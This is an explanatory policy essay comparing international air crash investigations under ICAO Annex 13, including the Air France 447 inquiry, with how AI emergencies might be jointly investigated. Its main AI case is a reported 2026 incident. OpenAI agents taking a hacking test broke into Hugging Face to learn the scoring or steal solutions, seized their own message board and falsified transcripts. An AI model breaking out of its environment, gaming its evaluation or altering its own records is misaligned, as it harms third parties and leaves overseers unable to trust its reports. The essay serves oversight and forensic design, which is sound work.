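# How air crashes differ from AI emergencies as subjects of joint international investigation

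## How countries investigate an air crash together, and why some want the same for AI

An air accident investigation is an official inquiry into why an aircraft crashed or came close to crashing. Most international airline flights have ties to several governments, and after a crash those governments take part in a single inquiry under common rules. These rules are based on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, or Chicago Convention, which governments negotiated in 1944. The convention also set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO publishes the investigation procedure as Annex 13, one of nineteen technical annexes to the convention.

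In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Members of the US Congress, advocacy groups and commentators asked for more outside scrutiny, and some of them drew a comparison with aviation.

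An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. An AI emergency is an incident serious and fast enough to call for government action, often by more than one country. A joint investigation is a single inquiry in which two or more countries have the right to take part, see evidence and comment on the findings. Air crashes are the best-known subject of such inquiries.

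### One crash, from the first message to the final report

Suppose an airliner crashes in Kenya. A French company designed the aircraft and a German plant assembled it. An Irish leasing firm owns it and has registered it in Ireland, and a Portuguese airline was flying it. Several of the dead are Canadian. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) gives each of these countries a role in the inquiry.

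| Role | Which country holds it | In the example | Part in the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The country on whose territory the accident happens | Kenya | Leads |
| State of Registry | The country that has the aircraft on its register | Ireland | May send an accredited representative |
| State of the Operator | The country where the airline has its main place of business | Portugal | May send an accredited representative |
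| State of Design | The country with jurisdiction over the firm responsible for the design | France | May send an accredited representative |
| State of Manufacture | The country with jurisdiction over the firm responsible for final assembly | Germany | May send an accredited representative |
| State of the victims | A country whose citizens died or suffered serious injury | Canada | May send an expert with narrower rights |

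An accredited representative is the person a country with a recognised interest in a crash appoints to take part in another country's investigation. The representative normally comes from the appointing country's accident investigation authority.

Kenya must first notify Ireland, Portugal, France and Germany "with a minimum of delay". It must also notify ICAO, because the aircraft is a jet. The message covers the aircraft, its route and position, the number of casualties and any dangerous goods on board, and Kenya must send it even if some details are missing. The four countries reply with what they know about the aircraft and crew, and name the representatives they intend to send. Each country has a right to take part, but in a case like this it must appoint a representative if Kenya specifically asks it to participate.

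Kenya must also open the investigation and take responsibility for how it is run. It may hand all or part of the work to another country or to a regional investigation body if both sides agree. If the aircraft had crashed in the open ocean, Ireland would lead, as State of Registry. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. The authority appoints an investigator-in-charge, who controls the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic records. If France asks Kenya to leave the wreckage undisturbed until the French representative arrives, Kenya must comply as far as is practicable, though rescuers may move whatever they need to reach people.

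If Kenya does nothing, Ireland may ask in writing to take over the investigation. After Ireland, the right to ask passes to Portugal, France and Germany, in that order. If Kenya does not reply within thirty days, the country that asked should go ahead with whatever information it has. ICAO adds in a note that taking over the investigation does not necessarily give that country access to the accident site, the wreckage or any other evidence in Kenya.

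During the inquiry, the four accredited representatives can do nearly everything the Kenyan investigators can, under the control of the investigator-in-charge. They can visit the scene, examine the wreckage, obtain witness information and suggest lines of questioning. They have "full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible", receive copies of the documents, and attend the read-out of the recorders and the testing of components. They also join the meetings on causes and recommendations. In return, they must give Kenya all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal the progress of the inquiry without Kenya's consent.

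Companies take part through the countries' representatives. France may bring advisers proposed by the design company, and Germany may bring advisers proposed by the assembler. Ireland or Portugal must bring at least one adviser proposed by the airline. Each country's representative supervises its advisers, so the engineers who know the aircraft best take part from the start without running the investigation.

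Other countries have fewer rights. A country that supplies information, laboratories or experts at Kenya's request may also appoint a representative, but Kenya can limit that person's role to the matter the country helped with. Canada's expert may visit the scene, see factual information that Kenya has approved for release, follow the progress of the work and receive the final report, but Canada has no access to the raw evidence or the deliberations.

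Two different documents are called the preliminary report, and both have a thirty-day deadline. Kenya must send one to the participating states and to ICAO, unless it has already filed a fuller data report. The other is for the public, and ICAO recommends that the authority publish it, with the facts established so far, after accidents that draw heightened attention. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), an airline trade association's summary of the procedure, lists only the public report among its steps.

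The Kenyan authority sends a draft of its final report to the participating states for comment. They have thirty days to respond, or sixty if they ask for more time. No country can veto the report, but Kenya must either work the substance of their comments into the text or, if the commenting country prefers, print the comments as an appendix. The appendix may include only specific technical points on which the two sides could not agree.

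Kenya must publish the final report "as soon as possible and, if possible, within twelve months". A country that misses this target must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues it has found. The final report gives the facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. Investigators must send out urgent recommendations without waiting for the report. A government that receives a recommendation has ninety days to reply with what it has done or is considering, or with its reasons for doing nothing.

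Practice falls well short of this. *Silence as Risk*, by the aviation lawyers Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026), cites IATA data on 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 57 per cent led to a published final report, leaving about 116 without one. Some of those investigations will still be in progress, but the paper also describes annual statements that never appear or that repeat the previous year's. It names parallel criminal proceedings as the most common source of delay. National security, conflicts of interest and a shortage of specialists account for much of the rest.

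### The legal basis, and the amendment of March 2026

The treaty requires much less than the procedure above. Article 26 of the Chicago Convention applies when an aircraft of one member state has an accident in the territory of another, and the accident involves death or serious injury or indicates a serious technical defect in the aircraft or in air navigation facilities. The country where it happened must then hold an inquiry, following ICAO's procedure as far as its own laws permit. It must also let the State of Registry appoint observers and send that state the report and findings. In the example, Article 26 gives rights to Ireland but not to Portugal, France, Germany or Canada.

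Annex 13 adds rules on matters that Article 26 does not cover. ICAO's governing council adopted it in 1951, reasoning that an annex could do this as long as it did not contradict the treaty. Later editions made the observers accredited representatives with a list of rights, and gave the same rights to the countries of the operator, the designer and the manufacturer. The current edition covers accidents wherever they occur, including those to an aircraft in its own country, and counts a missing aircraft as an accident. It also covers serious incidents, which differ from accidents "only in the result". From 26 November 2026 it will apply to certain remotely piloted aircraft, and investigators will then be entitled to examine the ground station and data link as well as the aircraft.

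These additions are less binding than the treaty. ICAO divides its provisions into Standards, which countries undertake to conform to, and Recommended Practices, which they undertake only to try to follow. Under Article 38, a country that finds a Standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference and may then keep its own practice. In 1951 the council resolved that countries may deviate in this way from any provision of Annex 13 except the three duties of Article 26: to hold the inquiry, to admit observers from the State of Registry, and to send that state the findings. France thus has its seat in the Kenyan investigation under a rule that Kenya could lawfully have opted out of by giving notice. This makes the model easier to copy for AI, because governments signed only a short article and let a technical body build on it, without a treaty obliging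 them to share everything.

Governments also have to do little for new provisions to take effect. Two-thirds of ICAO's 36-member council must vote for an amendment. It then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval, so a government that does nothing has accepted it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2026) treats the latest change, Amendment 20, as binding under international law once the ICAO council adopts it.

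ICAO adopted that amendment on 27 March 2026, and it becomes applicable on 23 November 2028. Until then the July 2024 edition applies, and *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026) still lists it as current. ICAO acted because some countries had ended their safety investigations early, or passed them to other bodies, after accidents with signs of what it calls unlawful interference, such as sabotage or a shooting-down. The final reports on those accidents were late or never appeared.

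The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the changes as they stood in draft:

- The 2024 edition promises investigators unrestricted access to "all available evidential material". The word "available" goes, because authorities could use it to justify withholding evidence.
- A new note makes clear that a country must finish its safety investigation even when it suspects an unlawful act.
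- New guidance encourages a country with a conflict of interest to hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, or to invite ICAO to observe.
- The preliminary report to ICAO's accident database disappears. This appears to be the thirty-day report that goes to governments, which would leave the recommendation to publish one for the public in place.
- Countries will have to send ICAO their final reports on aircraft above 2,250 kg, where the threshold is now 5,700 kg.

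Neither ICAO's announcement nor the Commission's paper mentions any change to who leads an investigation, who may send representatives, how long they have to comment, or the twelve-month target. That is not conclusive, because ICAO had not published a consolidated text when Stovold and colleagues wrote in May 2026. They read the amendment as a real tightening of expectations but note that it brings no sanctions. The first change probably matters most. ICAO's rules treat notes and attachments as explanation and guidance, so the second and third changes add no new obligation.

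### Prevention as the sole objective

The sole objective of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents and incidents, and this rule shapes all the others. Because "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", naming a cause does not assign fault.

Prosecutors and courts may pursue the same crash, but only in separate proceedings. To maintain that separation, ICAO restricts the use of certain investigation records for other purposes, such as cockpit voice recordings, witness statements to investigators, and the investigators' own analysis and drafts. A country may release these records only if an authority it has designated decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. In a court case, the authority must first be satisfied that a material fact cannot be settled without the record. These limits are meant to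 keep witnesses willing to talk, since a mechanic who expects his statement to be read out at his trial will tell investigators less.

This does not amount to an amnesty. The final report is public, and ICAO only recommends that countries consider keeping it out of liability proceedings. When someone requests a protected record, the authority considers, among other factors, any signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. Judging by the figures on missing reports, the criminal case comes first in some countries.

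### The argument for applying the model to AI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published two technical reports on it, one of its own and one by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. In a letter to the company released by his office, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited The New York Times and alleged that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit, allowed data on only a single week of the episode and limited other access. In a reply to OpenAI published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained of the inquiry's "limited scope" and of the company's failure to release its logs, the stored records of what a system received, produced and did. Both men are critics of the company, and Blumenthal was relaying a newspaper's account. But even if their complaints are set aside, OpenAI, which trained the model, was the subject of the inquiry, held the evidence and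 published the results.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI testing with aviation. It argues that if Boeing found a structural problem while testing an aircraft, Boeing would not be the only one to judge it, whereas AI companies both run the tests and decide what counts as passing. This comparison is about certification, the approval of an aircraft before it carries passengers. It supports independent oversight in general, but crash inquiries are a different institution, and copying them for AI needs a separate justification.

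There are good reasons to want similar rules for AI. Annex 13 deals with the manufacturer's conflict of interest while still drawing on its knowledge. Under similar rules in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers would have worked as advisers under a government's representative, and an investigator-in-charge would have decided which weeks of logs mattered. The sole-objective rule would also help, because a developer that expects lawsuits has reason to tell investigators as little as it can, and protecting what its staff say removes part of that reason. Other developers could benefit too. OpenAI's rival Anthropic also had security incidents that Casar wanted explained, and a weakness in one company's test environment may well exist in another's. If safety recommendations went to every developer, each with a deadline for reply, developers would learn from one another's failures faster than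 through voluntary disclosure.

The history of aviation is also evidence against the objection that rivals will not cooperate. At Chicago in 1944, the American and British delegations fought over who could fly which routes and at what fares. They left much of the dispute to later bilateral deals but still agreed on the technical rules. Today the home governments of competing aircraft makers routinely take part in each other's investigations.

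Most advocates, however, are asking only for national measures. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Brendan Steinhauser led a letter asking President Trump to open a government investigation with support from independent auditors, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the group's *In the News*. In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the group Public Citizen urged Congress to hold hearings and consider mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluations and oversight before release. Blumenthal and Casar wrote to American companies, and the bills for an AI investigation board would create an American one.

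A national board would be worth having, and it may have to come first. National authorities, rather than ICAO, normally investigate crashes. Annex 13 requires every country to have an independent authority and sets out the duties these authorities owe each other. Suppose an American developer's agent corrupts the records of a hospital in Lisbon. With only a US board, Portugal would learn what the US chose to share. Under a counterpart of Annex 13, the US would have to tell Portugal what it knew, Portuguese investigators could read the logs and question the engineers, and Portugal could have its disagreements printed in the report. It might even lead the inquiry. A joint investigation needs such rights across borders, and setting up a US board would not by itself create them.

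### Six conditions and one test

The drafters of Annex 13 could take a good deal for granted about aircraft and the countries that fly them. Six features of aviation carry most of the weight, and each is in some doubt for AI:

1. A crash leaves physical wreckage and recorders that investigators can seize, guard and examine again, while much of the evidence of an AI incident sits in logs under the developer's control.
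2. A crash happens in a place, and the place usually settles which country leads.
3. Aviation has a mature science of failure, with which investigators can usually trace a crash to its causes, while the study of why an AI model acted as it did is young.
4. A few manufacturers build most of the world's airliners in nearly identical copies, so a finding about one aircraft applies to a whole fleet, whereas anyone can copy, alter and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public.
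5. Countries share an interest in safe flight, since their citizens board each other's aircraft, while a finding about an advanced AI system may look to a rival like an advantage to keep.
6. The Chicago Convention leaves out military and other state aircraft, so no government has to show foreigners its secrets, while the same AI model can serve a bank and an army.

These differences between AI and aviation do not by themselves rule out joint investigation of AI emergencies, because aviation had gaps of its own and governments closed several of them with rules. The open ocean belongs to no country, so the State of Registry leads investigations of crashes there. Many countries cannot read out a damaged flight recorder, so ICAO recommends that they use another country's laboratory. The importance of each difference depends on whether a comparable remedy exists. A difference is a bridgeable gap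 if countries could plausibly agree on a rule, record or institution that would remedy it, and a fatal gap otherwise.

Any proposed remedy has to pass two tests against a real case: it would have let investigators from more than one country find out what happened, and the governments concerned could have been expected to agree to it beforehand. A duty to keep every log for ten years and open it to any foreign government would solve many problems of evidence, but no government with a leading AI company is likely to accept it. The best guide to what governments would accept is precedent, above all what the same governments have already accepted for aircraft. The gap is fatal if every remedy anyone can think of fails at least one test.

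## Physical evidence in the Air France 447 and Hugging Face investigations

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The crash is a good case for judging how much investigators depend on physical evidence, the first of the six conditions, because they worked without most of it for almost two years. The aircraft came down in international waters, so France led the inquiry as State of Registry, through its accident investigation bureau, the BEA. France was also the country of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer, which gave other countries more reason than usual to want to see the evidence for themselves.

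### Air France 447 with and without its recorders

In its last minutes, the aircraft automatically sent 24 maintenance messages by satellite to Air France. Airlines use such messages to have mechanics and spare parts ready when an aircraft lands. The BEA learned from the messages within days that the airspeed measurements had disagreed with one another and that the autopilot had disconnected. The messages did not include altitude, pitch angle or the pilots' actions. The last position report came about four minutes before the last message, so the wreck could have been anywhere in a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres.

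Ships collected about a thousand pieces of floating debris, including the tail fin. Many parts had buckled from the bottom upwards. By the time of its *Interim report on the accident on 1st June 2009*, a month after the crash, the BEA had concluded that the aircraft hit the water in one piece, roughly level and falling fast. Oxygen mask containers from the cabin were still closed, so the cabin had not lost pressure in flight. This evidence ruled out a break-up at altitude, but nobody could say why a sound aircraft had come down. The BEA thought the faulty airspeed readings were only part of the explanation, and it had still not established the causes when it published its *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009* that December.

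Air France 447's flight recorders carried acoustic beacons that ran for about thirty days, and searches in 2009 and 2010 failed to find the recorders. In April 2011 underwater vehicles located the wreck at a depth of about 3,900 metres. In the first two days of May a remotely operated submarine brought up both recorders' memory units, which were readable after 23 months in salt water.

BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) bases its account largely on those recordings. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, for less than a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that the wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It then fell for about three and a half minutes. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*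 (2012) quotes the bureau's description of the copilot's actions as "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. Investigators had learned how this sequence began from the maintenance messages and how it ended from the debris, but they needed the recorders to learn what happened in between.

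Several organisations had a stake in the result, but none of them controlled the wreckage. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France already knew of deficiencies in the probes, and the airline had begun fitting new ones two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed earlier icing events and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

Wreckage exists whether or not the manufacturer cooperates, and there is a limited amount of it, so a team can hope to examine everything that matters. It also lasts, in this case for two years on the seabed, and investigators from several countries can look at the same piece of metal. When the BEA opened the memory units in May 2011, investigators from Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States attended. The BEA still depended partly on the companies, because Airbus and Air France paid for the search that found the wreck, and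 investigators needed Airbus's engineers to help interpret the data.

The decisive evidence in the Air France 447 investigation was a digital log, protected by the flight recorder's strong casing. Airliners carry flight recorders because regulators require them, and the rules also determine how complete the recordings are. The copilot who was flying sat on the right, but the recorder stored what the left-hand instruments displayed, so the BEA could not establish exactly what he had seen. It recommended recording the right-hand displays as well, filming the instrument panel, and fitting beacons that last ninety days, which ICAO now requires on large aircraft. Much of aviation's seemingly natural advantage thus comes from rules that governments wrote after investigators had lacked something they needed.

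### How outsiders came to investigate OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill and looking for information that would help them pass. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 19 July led its staff to examine files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own inquiry. Neither company could have confidently linked the agents to the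 intrusion from its own records alone. Air crash investigators rarely have to work out which aircraft was involved, because its registration is painted on the fuselage.

OpenAI then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, which it describes as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". In the United States, that arrangement often lets a company keep the results confidential. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work without payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

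*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results and includes a frank history of the inquiry. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, from 29 to 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning text during a run, and about 150,000 entries from an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, the whole message board of some 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

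OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. With more time, they could trace messages to the agents that had written them, and they found that their transcripts were seriously incomplete. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could match only three to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which left out most of what the agents did.

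For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search that the investigators could check for completeness. The investigators already had some of these, and their total came to about 1,300. They judged that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the message board activity in the period they were studying, and much of their account changed. They discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on this visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have had a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

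### Eighteen person-days and 70,000 messages

The 1.2 million entries contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files, from about 1,200 agents. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators were on the premises for six days, which gave them at most eighteen person-days. To review everything, each investigator would have had to cover nearly 3,900 messages and files a day. Working twelve hours a day, they would have had about eleven seconds for each item.

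The transcripts were even harder to review, because there were about 72 for each person-day and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about fifty hours to read.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They found no sign that it had, but were not confident they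 would have noticed.

An air crash can also produce more data than anyone can read line by line. The recorders on Flight 447 stored more than a thousand different measurements, and the BEA used software to analyse them. The two cases differ partly because the BEA took three years over its final report, and partly because it used different tools. Software that plots altitude against time does the same thing on every run, and an engineer can check it on a flight whose details are already known. A model that summarises another model's reasoning is much harder to check. Wijk and colleagues thought that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, so a larger and slower inquiry would have helped, but a case of this size would still have needed AI analysis.

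### What lay out of reach

OpenAI set the study period at 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This fits Senator Blumenthal's complaint about a single week of data, although the agreed period was longer. The scope excluded the unauthorised messages that agents had been leaving each other during training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that went on after 13 July.

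OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, how the behaviour had arisen in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. In a crash inquiry, the investigating authority sets the scope, and the matters left out here, such as earlier warnings and failed safeguards, are usually among the first it examines. OpenAI discussed some of them in its own report, including alerts in June and early July that with hindsight could have led to an earlier response. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

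Some limits applied even within the agreed scope:

- The investigators could not put questions to the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could only ask for data, which OpenAI then extracted.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators worked out approximate ones and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.
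- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by 19 July at the latest, so they might have deleted or changed messages before anyone made a copy. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not exclude it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It cut all but thirty of more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The report paraphrases some of the removed extracts. The investigators state that, apart from cuts they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

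Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". That is accurate, and Cotra herself has said that outsiders should not have to rely on companies to volunteer access. But it does not show that OpenAI obstructed the work. The company twice extended the visits, shared over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and made nine of its researchers available for long conversations. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. However, OpenAI did all of this voluntarily, and the next developer can decline to do any of it.

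### What Hugging Face knew on its own

Hugging Face had evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI knew of its own part in the intrusion, described how the attacker had got in, which credentials it had taken, and which public models and datasets showed no sign of tampering. The company had also brought in outside forensic specialists and informed the police.

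*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a later, fuller timeline, in which Hugging Face reports reconstructing about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It matched its own platform logs with logs the agents had left on an outside server they were using as a base. Recovering the agents' logs while fighting off the intrusion was partly luck, because Hugging Face would have had only its own logs if the agents had worked from a server it could not reach.

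Hugging Face's records appear to have been good enough to establish what happened to the company, but much weaker on who did it and why. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was running on a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or on an open-weight model without restrictions. The later timeline describes the attacker as a single agent, but the METR and Redwood team, which had the transcripts, counted about 700. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal the solutions to the test. The transcripts of a group of 100 agents indicated that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are rough because an AI system classified the motives and the investigators did not check its work in detail.

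Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its own logs. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. METR and Redwood had the same problem at OpenAI, which turned the filters off for them. An official investigator would be in an awkward position if it needed the company under investigation to approve the use of its tools. Hugging Face's experience suggests that investigators could avoid this by installing and testing a suitable model in advance.

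An intrusion into someone else's systems is easier to investigate than an incident inside one company, because it leaves traces with at least two organisations. The unauthorised messages of May stayed almost entirely within OpenAI, and no outsider had records to check the company's account against.

### Access, and which evidence disappears first

The computer scientists Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that what investigators can conclude about an AI system depends above all on what they can access. They distinguish three levels. White-box access includes the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data and the history of its development. Grey-box access covers records of the model in use, such as logs, instructions and traces of its actions, but not the model itself. With black-box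 access, investigators see only the model's inputs and outputs, and depend on the developer for anything more.

OpenAI had white-box access to its own incident. Hugging Face began with close to black-box access and improved on it with the logs it recovered. The METR and Redwood team had very good grey-box access, because the transcripts included reasoning text that companies using a commercial model often cannot see. But the team had no weights or training data, and could not run the main model even as an ordinary customer would. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that real cases mix these levels.

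They also rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears, on the model of an established rule in computer forensics that investigators should collect the most short-lived evidence first. Their order has nine levels:

1. The working memory of the chips that run the model, which new data may overwrite within a single request.
2. The full text in front of the model at that moment, including its instructions and any documents it has retrieved.
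3. Messages on their way to and from other software.
4. The memory of the host computer.
5. The logs of requests and responses.
6. The databases the model consults, which keep changing as people add and remove documents.
7. Stored traces of an agent's actions, and any notes it keeps for itself.
8. The weights.
9. The training data and the record of how the developer used it.

The first three are usually lost unless someone arranged beforehand to record them. The last two can survive for years and often best explain where a behaviour came from, but they normally stay with the developer. The harmed party therefore tends to have the least access to the evidence that would explain the harm. Air investigators face this problem less, because the durable evidence of a crash is on the ground or the seabed.

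Emergency repairs also destroy evidence. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and preserved its storage, as an investigator would want. After 19 July, it wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had taken over and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database. OpenAI does not mention copying the machines first in its account of those days. Hugging Face also rebuilt its affected machines. Both companies had good security reasons, since an intruder may have left a way back in. Annex 13 addresses the same conflict at crash sites through its exception for rescuers.

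| | Wreckage | Flight recorder | Logs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Nobody; it results from the crash | The aircraft's own equipment, under a legal duty | Whoever runs the software, often by choice | The developer, through training |
| Who holds it after the event | The investigating authority | The investigating authority | The developer, the victim and any company in between, each with its own part | The developer, or anyone at all if the model is open-weight |
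| Can someone alter it unnoticed? | With difficulty, as tampering tends to leave marks | With difficulty once it is in custody | Yes, unless an outsider has an early copy or fingerprint | Yes, unless an outsider has an early fingerprint |
| How long it lasts | Years | Years, though the device overwrites older data in flight | From days to years, as the holder decides | As long as someone keeps a copy |
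| Can investigators copy it exactly? | No | The data, yes | Yes | Yes, but a copy is as valuable as the original |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so an outsider who has the fingerprint can detect later changes without seeing the contents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want something broader called model version attestation, which is a dated and verifiable link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. A developer may update or retire a model between the incident and the inquiry, and without attestation investigators have to rely on the developer's word that they are testing the right one.

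### Whether a rule could close the gap

There is a strong argument that this gap makes joint investigation unworkable. The best evidence of an AI incident exists because the developer chose to record it, is stored on the developer's computers, and can be changed without trace. In the Hugging Face case, the agents themselves falsified some of it. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These were all small and obvious experiments, but the researchers could have missed more skilful falsification. A foreign government would have to trust the company, and perhaps the company's government, at every step.

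A flight recorder, like an AI system's logs, keeps a digital record of a machine's behaviour. Governments made flight recorders trustworthy by requiring airlines to carry them and by giving investigators custody of them after a crash. Similar rules for AI could produce much fuller records than any that come from a crash. The BEA never learned exactly what the copilot of Flight 447 saw on his instruments. The METR and Redwood team could read the text in which hundreds of agents worked out what to do next, although it is unclear how far such text explains a model's behaviour.

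Storing full transcripts from incidents of this kind would be inexpensive. At a generous ten million tokens per transcript and about four bytes per token, all 1,300 transcripts would take up about 52 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and full transcripts for 50,000 of them would take up about two terabytes, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Recording every conversation with the public would take far more storage and raise privacy problems that an internal test does not.

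Suppose developers had to record every run of an agent with such abilities, timestamp each action, and keep the records for six months. Each day they would send fingerprints of the new records to an outside authority. After a serious incident they would have to preserve everything relevant, including a copy of any machine they needed to wipe. Investigators from the countries concerned could then search the records on the developer's premises and have tests run on a locked copy of the model.

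Under this rule, the Hugging Face investigators would have had records of the May events in July. They would have chosen the transcripts themselves, and would not have spent two of their three visits finding out what was missing. Fingerprints from 8 July onwards would have shown whether anyone altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. The duty has to apply all the time, as it does for a flight recorder, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until a week after it had ended. By then, an order to preserve evidence would have come too late for anything the company had not kept.

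A fingerprint cannot show that a record was true when the system wrote it. Aviation has the same problem. The recorder on Flight 447 accurately stored false airspeeds from the iced probes, and investigators recognised them as false because they conflicted with other measurements. Investigators can similarly compare an agent's transcript with its developer's network records and its victim's logs. The false airspeeds were accidental, however, whereas some of these agents were trying hard to make their cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this effort was aimed at the test's automatic scorer and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Investigators could not count on that in every case, so at least one set of records has to be kept where the agents cannot alter it.

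Governments might agree to such a rule in advance, since part of it already exists in European law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep the logs and report serious incidents. These duties take effect in stages. They would probably not have helped here, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI says the main model was never intended for release. Extending the duties to internal testing would be new, but it would not require any government to accept a principle it has so far rejected for AI in general. Aviation also offers a precedent for starting with a limited rule. The cockpit voice recorder on Flight 447 kept only the last two hours of sound, and rules restrict who may hear it.

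Weights are harder to share because anyone with a copy of them has the model. No government is likely to let a rival's investigators take home a copy of a leading model's weights. Investigators may not need one, since they could watch tests on a locked model, much as accredited representatives attend the testing of aircraft components. They would learn less than the developer can, particularly about training, but considerably more than METR and Redwood could.

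This evidence suggests that the gap can be closed when a known developer runs the model on its own computers. The gap is much wider when a stranger downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Nobody required to keep records would then hold the agent's side of the record. Like Hugging Face on 16 July, investigators would have a detailed log of the damage but no idea whose agent had caused it.

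## Where an event happened in the Medicare portal and Grok cases

Under Annex 13, much of what follows an air crash depends on where it happened. The country where the aircraft came down normally hears of the accident first, has to tell the other countries involved when and where it happened, and leads the investigation.

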